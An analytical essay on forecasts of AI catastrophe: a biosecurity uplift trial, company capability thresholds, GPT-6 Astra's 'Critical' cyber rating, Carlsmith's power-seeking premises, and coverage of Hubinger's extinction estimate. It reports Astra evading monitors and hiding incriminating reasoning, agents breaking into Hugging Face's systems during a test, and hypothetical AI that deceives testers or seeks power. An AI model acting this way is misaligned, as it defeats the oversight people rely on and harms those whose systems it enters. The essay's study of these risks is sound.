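The institute surveyed a new panel about the trial: 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a median forecast that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without LLMs and 27% with them. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%. Chance may explain some of the gap because the groups were small, but the typical forecast in every group was too high.

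The panel also estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, after learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 members answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The table compares the medians with those from the earlier study.

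| Assumption | Median risk for 2028 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| A model matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| The same, with safeguards on models and DNA orders | 0.4% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| None, before the trial's results | 0.3% | Parry and colleagues |
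| None, after the trial's results | 0.2% | Parry and colleagues |
| A later trial finds 25% success with LLMs and 5% without | 0.7% | Parry and colleagues |
| Half of the participants in such a trial succeed | 1.3% | Parry and colleagues |

The most informative figure is the new panel's starting median of 0.3%. Active Site first contacted the institute about the trial in August 2025, so the panel answered after the institute had announced that o3 matched the virologists. If the panel had shared the earlier experts' view of the test, its median should have been near 1.5%. The lower figure shows that the fivefold revision had not become the general view among people whom the institute considers qualified to judge. It does not show that anyone went back on an earlier answer, because the respondents were not the same and some of the new ones may not have heard about o3.

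The earlier experts' own answers also suggest that 1.5% was too high for a test result. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI had actually enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. A test score is at best a sign that this might be possible. Suppose that a model which passes the test either gives novices this ability or changes nothing. Even if the ability were certain, the estimate should rise only to 1.25%, and if it had a 20% chance, the estimate should be

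0.2 × 1.25% + 0.8 × 0.3% = 0.49%.

An expert could defend 1.5% by pointing to another danger, such as the help a model gives people who already have laboratory training. The test is better evidence about trained people than about novices, because its questions are ones that working virologists get stuck on. The trial provides no evidence about trained people. But the experts may also have answered the two questions without comparing them, or the medians of 46 people's answers may differ by chance.

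For novices, the trial matters more than the test score. About 5% of those with access to o3 completed the core tasks. The new panel expects this to rise to only 7% if Active Site repeats the trial in 2026 and to 11% in 2030. Even a fivefold benefit in the laboratory would raise the panel's median estimate of the risk only from 0.3% to 0.7%, because an attacker would still have to want to cause an epidemic, choose a suitable virus and release it successfully.

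*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives another way to turn an ability into a probability. It considers an AI system that enables an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that also produces significant results in a study of operational risk. Such a system might raise the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%, which the report equates to about 10,000 expected deaths or $120 billion in damage a year. The counts in Active Site's trial give a 95% interval of roughly −10 to +7 percentage points for the effect of LLMs on the core tasks, so a 10-point increase looks unlikely for the models of mid-2025 over eight weeks, even on tasks that are easier than making influenza.

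This dispute matters less in practice than the fivefold gap suggests, because it affects only decisions about measures that cost between about $2.4 billion and $12 billion a year. The safeguards in the first study removed about two thirds of the risk. The damage estimate above works out at $12 million per death, so removing two thirds of a 1.5% risk of 100,000 deaths is worth about $12 billion a year, and removing two thirds of a 0.3% risk is worth about $2.4 billion. The $2.4 billion figure may be too high, because part of the 0.3% probably comes from laboratory accidents, which screening DNA orders would not prevent.

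### Thresholds for abilities

AI companies use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards whatever the estimated chance of harm. For biological weapons, OpenAI calls the relevant level "High" and Anthropic calls it CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* treats the two as roughly equivalent, with both reached if an AI system can substantially help novices, such as people with an undergraduate science background, to make or obtain such weapons. The next level up covers helping experts develop new threats.

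In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against misuse and theft because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. In July OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, "High" in biology as a precaution, again without definitive evidence. It had begun to prepare in June, when its models were approaching that level, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

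"Cannot rule out" reverses the burden of proof, so the safeguards apply unless the company can show that the model lacks the ability. This can be sensible even when the ability is unlikely. If the safeguards would prevent twenty times as much damage as they cost when a model has the ability, they break even at a 5% probability that it does.

The standard therefore involves the probability that a model has an ability, rather than the probability of a catastrophe. Neither company said how unlikely an ability must be before it counts as ruled out, so outsiders cannot tell whether two companies using the same words would act at the same probability.

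Ruling out an ability also becomes harder as models improve. A low score on a virology test is good evidence that a model cannot help much, but a high score does not show whether it can. A laboratory trial is more informative but much slower. During the eight weeks of Active Site's trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the results came out six months after the trial ended. A company that waited for such evidence would usually have replaced the tested model by the time the results came out.

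The trial's result suggests that the models of summer 2025 gave novices modest help, which may not count as substantial. This does not mean that the precautions taken that year were a mistake. Neither company could have known the result in May or July, and it would probably not have ruled out substantial help anyway, because its interval extends to 2.6 times the chance of success on a typical task.

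### GPT-6 Astra above the highest threshold

OpenAI's safety rules also have a level above "High", called "Critical", which its model GPT-6 Astra reached for cyberattacks in 2026. OpenAI published the rules as *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and revised them in April 2025. Outsiders had not agreed on what should happen when a model reached "Critical". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the revision, describes "Critical" on the older scale as a point at which to stop training and ideally return to an earlier version of the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a less favorable commentary, objects that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to that level.

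A model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world systems and develop working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring it for dangerous actions during training and testing.

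By 1 September OpenAI had stronger evidence. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. In a test on 20 recently disclosed flaws, it discovered and used two others that nobody had reported. OpenAI rated the model "Critical", its first at that level, and said in the same announcement that it would release the model soon.

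The release followed two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. The restrictions applied only to advanced cybersecurity work, which OpenAI at first limited to a small group of testers. The rating delayed parts of Astra's development and release while the company strengthened its protections. Separately, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks because agents running on a different OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July.

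OpenAI's framework allows it to release such a model if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This makes sense in principle, because the risk depends on the safeguards as well as the model's ability. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it complied about a fifth as often (8.5% instead of 41%). If nothing else differed, a successful jailbreak of Astra could be almost five times as harmful before the expected harm exceeded the older model's.

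But attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. So OpenAI supplements refusals with filters, monitoring and tighter limits for suspicious accounts. However, the company found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also slow or stop legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

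OpenAI argued that Astra had the ability and that the remaining danger was acceptable, but it did not publish a probability. An outsider can check the evidence for the ability more easily than the conclusion about the danger. OpenAI defined the threshold, rated the model and decided whether its own safeguards were sufficient, whereas three centres independently calculate the probability of an asteroid impact. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August, between the warning about Astra and the final rating, that the company was also rewriting its framework.

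OpenAI has since released one model and held back another. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that its predecessor was rated only "High", and that OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers of its programme for security professionals. But on 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

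## Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of AI catastrophe: from 5% to more than 10%

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated a roughly 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He divided one route to catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them. About a year later he added a note raising the estimate to more than 10%, but did not change the six probabilities. He published all the numbers behind the 5% estimate, whereas OpenAI published no probability when it judged the remaining danger from GPT-6 Astra acceptable five years after his report.

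Carlsmith estimated the risk of a catastrophe in which AI systems beyond human control permanently take power from nearly everyone, destroying most of the value humanity's future could have had. People might survive it. His estimate excludes other AI disasters, such as a dictator using obedient AI systems to seize power. He chose 2070 as the end date because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see whether he was right.

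### The six premises

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They model the world well enough to predict what power over people would let them do. Power helps with almost any goal, so such a system with a faulty goal would have a reason to seek power and resist correction.

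Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
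| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Carlsmith took the first number from his own forecast of AI progress and from research at Open Philanthropy, and did not argue for it. He set the second at 80% rather than higher because collections of specialised programs might handle most tasks instead. One critic later described the 80% as the chance that anyone would try to build AI agents, but accepted a correction, because the premise covers only systems with all three properties.

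Carlsmith found the third premise harder to judge. Developers select systems that behave well on some measure, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' goals, so a system might behave well in training and pursue other goals afterwards. But developers can select strongly against any power-seeking they observe, and the threat of lawsuits and regulation discourages them from deploying a system they don't trust. He expected tests to expose many problems before deployment unless a system deceived its testers.

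In estimating the fourth and fifth premises, he expected smaller accidents to come first and serve as warnings. A trillion dollars in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, would fall far short of ending human control and could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. But a world that had failed to prevent that damage would already be in serious trouble, so he put the chance of disempowerment at 40% if it occurred.

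Because a catastrophe could also happen with one of the premises false, he would have added a percentage point or two to the total.

### How far the total moves

Only the third or fifth premise could raise the total above 10% by itself, and its probability would have to rise from 40% to about 78%. Certainty that the systems will arrive by 2070 would raise the total only to 7.9%.

Small changes to several premises have a larger effect. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives a total of 12.0%, and subtracting ten gives 1.8%. Two readers who follow Carlsmith's reasoning, one slightly more confident than he is at each step and the other slightly less, can therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of almost seven. When Carlsmith tried low and high values himself, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%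 depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. His later figure of more than 10% is above that range.

The report's reviewers disagreed far more. The philosopher David Thorstad's total was 0.00002%, or one in five million. He gave the third premise a probability of 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%, and those two choices alone would make his total 32,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, put the risk above 77%.

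### What the note of May 2022 leaves out

In the note, Carlsmith says that his estimate has risen to more than 10%. He gives no reason, revised premises or upper limit, so a reader cannot tell whether he meant 11% or 30%.

Carlsmith could have reached the higher estimate in several ways. Multiplying each of the first five probabilities by 1.15 doubles the total, although none of them rises by more than 12 percentage points. He may instead have revised only one. In replies to Soares that appeared in November 2021, he wrote that he was thinking about revising the fifth, because the worlds in which AI does a trillion dollars of damage may tend to be the ones in which it can take over. He did not say in the note whether he had done so.

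Moving from 5% to 10% requires a Bayes factor of only 2.1, so fairly modest evidence would have justified it. The p/q limit implies that in 2021 Carlsmith should have assigned at most a 50% probability to his estimate ever doubling.

### Why expected progress made him more worried

Carlsmith explained the revision a year after the note, in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). His report had put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the chance of building AI systems better than people at science, strategy and persuasion at 65%. Soon after releasing it, he noticed that these figures implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe once such systems existed. He was therefore predicting that, when he saw such a system, he would feel 92% sure that things would turn out fine. He expected to be much more frightened than that, and concluded that 5% was too low.

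Of the six reasons an estimate can rise, correcting an error best fits this case. Carlsmith allows that new evidence may also have contributed. He asks whether he had learned enough in the meantime to justify the rise, answers "maybe", and adds that he may simply have been wrong.

The essay also describes Carlsmith making the same mistake in his reactions to new models. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet part of him was surprised when he first used the latest ones. A friend had also said that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and Carlsmith agreed without much thought. Months later he read a paper about 25 AI agents in a simulated town who organised a Valentine's Day party, and he found himself taking the idea that humans live in a simulation too more seriously, even though he had been almost certain he would see something like it. He compares this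 to soldiers who know that the trenches will be terrible but do not feel it until they arrive.

He shows the inconsistency with an example about GPT-6, then a hypothetical model. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her overall estimate should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

But while GPT-6 is still abstract to her, she may guess that seeing a frighteningly capable model would raise her estimate to only 20%, which puts her current estimate at 18%. The model then arrives as she predicted, and she jumps to 50%. A forecaster at 18% can consistently assign at most a 36% chance to ever reaching 50%, yet she gave an 80% chance to the event that took her there. Like the passenger on the river boat, she could consistently have expected a small rise, but only from 18% to 20%.

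Carlsmith concludes that an estimate made at a distance can be too low because the forecaster has not imagined the event vividly enough. He advises forecasters to ask in advance how worried they would be in front of the finished system, and he tends to trust that future judgement because his future self will know more. By the same rule, if he sees such a system and finds it less alarming than he expected, that should lower his estimate.

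Carlsmith acknowledges that the rule has exceptions. A person with a phobia of flying, for example, knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but this is no reason to raise her estimate today. He calls the choice between the distant view and the close one a judgement call. His argument shows that a 5% estimate and the fear he expected to feel later cannot both be right, but it does not settle which is wrong. People who see a powerful model learn much more about what AI can do than about whether anyone can control it.

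He also warns against keeping a new estimate low to make the old one look reasonable. He writes that someone who once said 0.1% and now believes 10% should "just say 'oops.'"

### Whether multiplying premises makes the answer too low

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, praised the report but thought much of its estimate came from its method. A forecaster who splits any event into n steps and tries to sound reasonably unsure about each will give each about 50% and arrive near 1 in 2^n, which is about 1.6% for six steps but 12.5% for three. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Small errors also compound, so someone who underestimates each of six probabilities by a tenth of its value gets a product that is 47% too low.

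The main cause, according to Soares, is that forecasters don't revise the later steps enough after assuming that the earlier ones have happened. In a simple example, the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI, and each of three failures has a 20% chance if it is competent and an 80% chance if it is incompetent. Each failure considered alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is 26%, which is half of 0.8³ plus half of 0.2³. After one failure the world is probably incompetent, so the second failure has a 68% chance, and after both the third has a 76% chance.

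Carlsmith agreed that common causes of this kind exist and named general incompetence and very rapid AI progress as candidates. But he thought that the technical difficulty of making AI safe has little to do with when AI arrives or how well governments respond. He also argued that some events require several unlikely things to happen, such as being struck by lightning during a shark attack shortly after winning the lottery, and that nobody should estimate the chance of such an event in one step. He added in a forum discussion of the *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* that failing to break a claim into parts can hide how much must be true for it to hold.

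Carlsmith had also included a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. Its agreement with the longer version is weak evidence against Soares's objection, because he had tried to make the versions consistent.

Judging by Soares's own numbers, the method explains only a small part of his disagreement with Carlsmith. In the three-premise version, he gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. In the six-premise version, he got about 69%. The extra steps lowered his answer by about a tenth, while his and Carlsmith's estimates differed roughly fifteenfold. They disagreed much more about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether people would learn from a disaster. Soares pointed out that COVID-19, which cost $10 trillion, had not ended risky research on viruses. Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling, but cited the strong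 public reactions to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation.

Soares also showed that a forecaster can break survival into steps instead. In his illustration, which is not a forecast, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a careful research culture. If these have chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity has only a 22.5% chance of surviving. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three. This is a good objection, but it also applies to his own list of premises, though he believes that nearly every plausible story of an AI takeover includes most of them. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Carlsmith as its example of modeling a catastrophe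 that needs several conditions at once, and a later essay by Soares as its example of modeling one that any of several conditions can cause.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the London estimate, argued in his review that the six premises lead readers to picture one AI system or group of systems escaping control, whereas lasting safety requires that no developer anywhere deploys a dangerous one. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 65%. Carlsmith agreed that the report might have stressed this requirement more, but he did not want to forecast the chance of a good outcome instead, because that would bring in misuse of AI and unrelated disasters. Lifland's own probabilities for the six premises multiply to 30%.

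### Superforecasters on the same premises

Open Philanthropy, which still employed Carlsmith, funded the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report. The forecasters first answered alone, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, and gave their final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith published the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

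| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Superforecasters' product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder | 40% | 58% | 41.8% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 10.4% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.2% |
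| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | |

The superforecasters considered the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, which by itself would double the overall probability. They disagreed with him most on the fifth premise, judging permanent disempowerment one-eighth as likely as he did, even after a trillion dollars of damage. Their lower estimates for the fourth and sixth premises reduced the overall probability by further factors of 2.6 and 2.4. Carlsmith saw the sixth premise as largely a philosophical question, on which he had less reason to defer to forecasters.

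The two sides nearly agree on the chance of an AI disaster costing more than $1 trillion. Carlsmith's numbers imply 13.5%, and the superforecasters' medians imply 10.4%. Before any discount for damage that may be decades away, a measure that removed a tenth of this risk would be worth at least $13.5 billion on his figures and $10.4 billion on theirs. A government deciding whether to pay for such a measure would not need to resolve their disagreement about how likely humans are to lose control to AI.

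The product of the medians is 0.2%, but the superforecasters put the overall risk at 1% when asked directly. Medians taken from many people need not multiply to the median total, so the gap does not prove that anyone reasoned badly, but it is in the direction that Soares's objection predicts. In answer to separate questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. These multiply to 2.4%, over a much longer horizon.

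Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. He had not found their written arguments persuasive, their record on questions about the distant future was less proven, and he already knew that many thoughtful people saw less risk than he did. The last reason justifies making only a small revision, but not ignoring the result. He recognised that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him less worried. Suppose he had been at 10%, had seen an 80% chance that their numbers would be lower than his, and would have risen to 14% if they were not. To be coherent, he would have had to fall to 9% if they were lower.

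Such outside evidence may deserve more weight. Carlsmith had admitted in the report that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and that the people he discussed AI with most were already worried about it. He had tried to allow for both, though only "hazily". Investors and academic economists did not generally expect AI to cause explosive economic growth, and by 2023 he was counting that against his view too. These groups are less likely to have absorbed his colleagues' assumptions. However, they can doubt explosive growth for reasons that have little to do with whether people could control a very capable AI system.

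### The premises in late 2026

The first two premises now look more likely than the 65% and 80% Carlsmith gave them. Hacking is one of his examples of a task that brings power, and GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating shows how good AI has become at it. OpenAI's quick release of the model despite that rating suggests strong incentives to deploy such systems. This doesn't prove that Astra outperforms the best human hackers or has all three properties in Carlsmith's definition, but later systems have another 44 years to meet it before his deadline.

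If a reader treats both premises as settled, the other four probabilities from 2021 multiply to 9.9%. Someone who had accepted all of Carlsmith's original numbers would now put the risk at about 10%, without becoming more pessimistic about controlling AI. With the superforecasters' medians, the same step raises the product only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

Early arrival could also affect the third premise. In giving it 40%, Carlsmith took into account that 50 years is a long time to learn how to make AI safe, and Soares told him that the odds would be much better if AGI came after 2070. Carlsmith also relied on tests to reveal many dangers. Astra sometimes evaded monitors when instructed to, which shows an ability rather than a goal of its own but makes a clean test less reassuring. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises, lists a further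 precondition, that some systems can recognise whether they are in training or deployment. Such a system could behave well only during its tests.

There is less evidence on the fourth and fifth premises. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less than a trillion dollars of damage, and people regained control. OpenAI's training pause and its later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra are small examples of the corrective response that Carlsmith hoped for, though the company released GPT-6 Astra between the two. One company's reaction to a contained incident is weak evidence of how governments would handle a far larger one.

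In October 2023, Carlsmith reported moving towards the superforecasters but gave no new number. "More than 10%" is his estimate as of May 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so it is best quoted with that date. He attached no action threshold to that estimate or to his earlier 5%, and left what people should do about the risk as "a further question".

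## "More than 10%": how one researcher's estimate of extinction was reported in September 2026

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger estimated in a social media post that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was "more than 10%". The post drew 40 million views in two days. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, where his team studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Joseph Carlsmith gave the same figure for a different outcome, a permanent loss of human power by 2070.

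### What Hubinger wrote

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives by racing towards AI that improves itself. In the same thread he wrote, without giving a probability, that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

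Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces both men's posts, with Hubinger's reply time-stamped 83 minutes after the first. He began with "Jacob is correct here" and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He then gave his own estimate of the chance, writing "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) and was not clearly on track to find one.

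International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes a follow-up in which Hubinger called the risk from current models "low". He worried instead about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, and said this self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had thought. According to Gamereactor's *Artificial Intelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade"*, he linked to the company's August risk report, which also rated the present danger as low, though with less confidence than before.

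The estimate covers the period up to September 2036. It is Hubinger's own judgement, and he attached no condition, so it should already allow for the chance that governments or companies slow AI down. The ">" makes the figure a lower bound, so it is consistent with a probability of 11% or 60%.

The risk of extinction can be low today and still be high over ten years. Suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, and a 22% chance of killing everyone if it does. Her ten-year estimate is 11%, even if she puts this year's risk close to zero.

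Financial Express paraphrased the post as a greater than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans". Taken literally, "could" makes this the probability that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is a much weaker claim than the probability that it will. Most outlets took Hubinger to mean that AI would do it, which is the more natural reading.

Researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, as Fortune (2026) noted, but this time two current employees publicly backed the one who left: Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate was also similar to earlier ones. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Specialists had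 given such warnings for years, but millions of people were now hearing them for the first time. Hubinger mentioned no earlier estimate, so his post isn't evidence that he had become more worried.

### How the figure changed in retelling

Some outlets reported the estimate accurately. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* presented it as Hubinger's belief and included the ten-year horizon. Financial Express explained that it was his personal estimate, not an Anthropic forecast. Journalists at other outlets changed almost every part of the estimate.

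Reports often shortened the period in Hubinger's estimate. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opens with three researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", just above Hubinger's own words, "within the next decade". The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* also has "this decade", although the article itself has the correct period. Chen (2026) made the same mistake in the headline of *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, but not in the text. The writers probably combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's probability, which is an easy mistake to make because Hubinger had just said that Coxon was correct.

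The combination is much more alarming than what either man wrote. Hubinger's post appeared about 4.3 years before the end of 2030. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4.4% chance over those 4.3 years, and a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about a 22% chance over ten years. The constant rate is only an illustration, since Hubinger expects the danger to come from systems that do not exist yet. He thinks the risk by 2030 depends mainly on how soon superintelligence arrives, and he gave no date for that in either post.

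Chen's headline also attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), presenter Geoff Bennett seems to make the same mistake when he speaks of a "roughly 10 percent chance". TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) reports that, two days later, Coxon himself put the chance of extinction in the next ten years at 10% if AI companies do not get things under control.

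The Canadian newspaper L'Express was partly right when it later attributed 10% in ten years to Coxon, but it left out his condition. It also described this as the statement that attracted the most attention in September, although the posts that attracted that attention contained no probability. Coxon's estimate and Hubinger's may not be independent, because the two men had worked at the same company and Coxon gave his figure within days of Hubinger's post.

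Other reports presented Hubinger's personal estimate as a shared one. On PBS, Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal summarised his message as "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance". Hubinger had written "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally" about the number. The Los Angeles Times' summary attributed the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic". Briefly News' *Shut It Down* wrongly called Hubinger a former employee; the post was so unusual because he still worked at Anthropic.

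Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped the "more than" and added a condition, "without proper safeguards". The condition matters more than the missing words because it can change the size of the risk being reported. If there were a 50% chance of proper safeguards, and they removed the whole risk, an overall estimate of 10% would mean a 20% risk without them, so reporting 10% as the risk without safeguards would understate it by half. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, replaced the estimate with a "non-zero chance", which also describes the final 0.004% estimate for asteroid 2024 YR4.

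People drew different practical conclusions from Hubinger's post. Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited it in a letter to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that called for a multinational treaty on AI, according to a Sky News report carried by the radio station Gaydio. The estimate's time horizon matters greatly for a treaty because governments usually need years to negotiate one. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations, suspected that some of the messaging was marketing ahead of the companies' stock market listings, and she pleaded with investors not to invest in a company with such values.

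### Irving's 50% and Hinton's several figures

Geoffrey Irving gave a much higher estimate than Hubinger's. In remarks that the Ukrainian news site Glavred took from Britain's *Express*, he put the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50%, mostly because of actions over the next few to ten years. The deaths themselves could come later, so the two estimates are hard to compare. According to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him, Irving co-founded Resolution, which researches how to align superintelligence, and previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute.

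Irving explained that he used to answer "10–90%" because he did not feel able to be more precise. He then decided that the honest solution was to give the middle of that range, 50%. This changed how he reports his belief, but the evidence stayed the same. Someone who finds every value from 10% to 90% equally plausible should already assign the event a probability of 50%, the average of those values, and make the same decisions as someone who says 50%. A journalist who remembered only the 10% might still report that his estimate had risen fivefold.

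Irving's range of 10% to 90% is symmetrical, so the ordinary average and the geometric mean of the odds both give 50%. For a range of 1% to 50%, the first method gives 25.5% and the second about 9%. The ends of the range also need a justification, because a person who feels just as ignorant but starts from 1–50% will end up much less worried. Forecasters of nuclear escalation similarly got different answers by listing different outcomes.

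Irving expects his estimate to stay between 10% and 90% until humanity has either survived or died out. He does not expect any evidence about AI to be as decisive as the measurements that ruled out an Earth impact by asteroid 2024 YR4, so he concludes that people will have to act while they are still uncertain.

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given several estimates. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, quotes him giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years. It also quotes him in April 2024 putting the risk of "the existential threat" at "more than 50%". Scribner reports that he gave CNN a figure of 10–20% in August 2026. According to Zeteo, he told the BBC on 9 September that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate.

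Hinton may never have changed his mind, even though these figures rise sharply and then fall sharply. Only the first has a stated time horizon, and an existential threat can include outcomes that people survive. He may also have given his own reading of the arguments on one occasion and allowed for colleagues who disagree with him on another. He claims little precision for any of the figures. He told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", and the economist Tim Harford quotes him telling the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

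### Whether to give a number at all

Harford took up Hinton's remark in a *Financial Times* column on 23 September and questioned whether exchanging estimates of p(doom) is useful. Jake Gold (2026) goes further in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* and asks employees of AI companies to stop exchanging them.

Gold objects that a probability implies expertise and evidence. People who hear "10%" from a head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold adds that Hubinger left college only in 2019, and that researchers like him know little about biology, infrastructure or government. He would prefer them to describe the dangers in words. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not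 Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was only months away.

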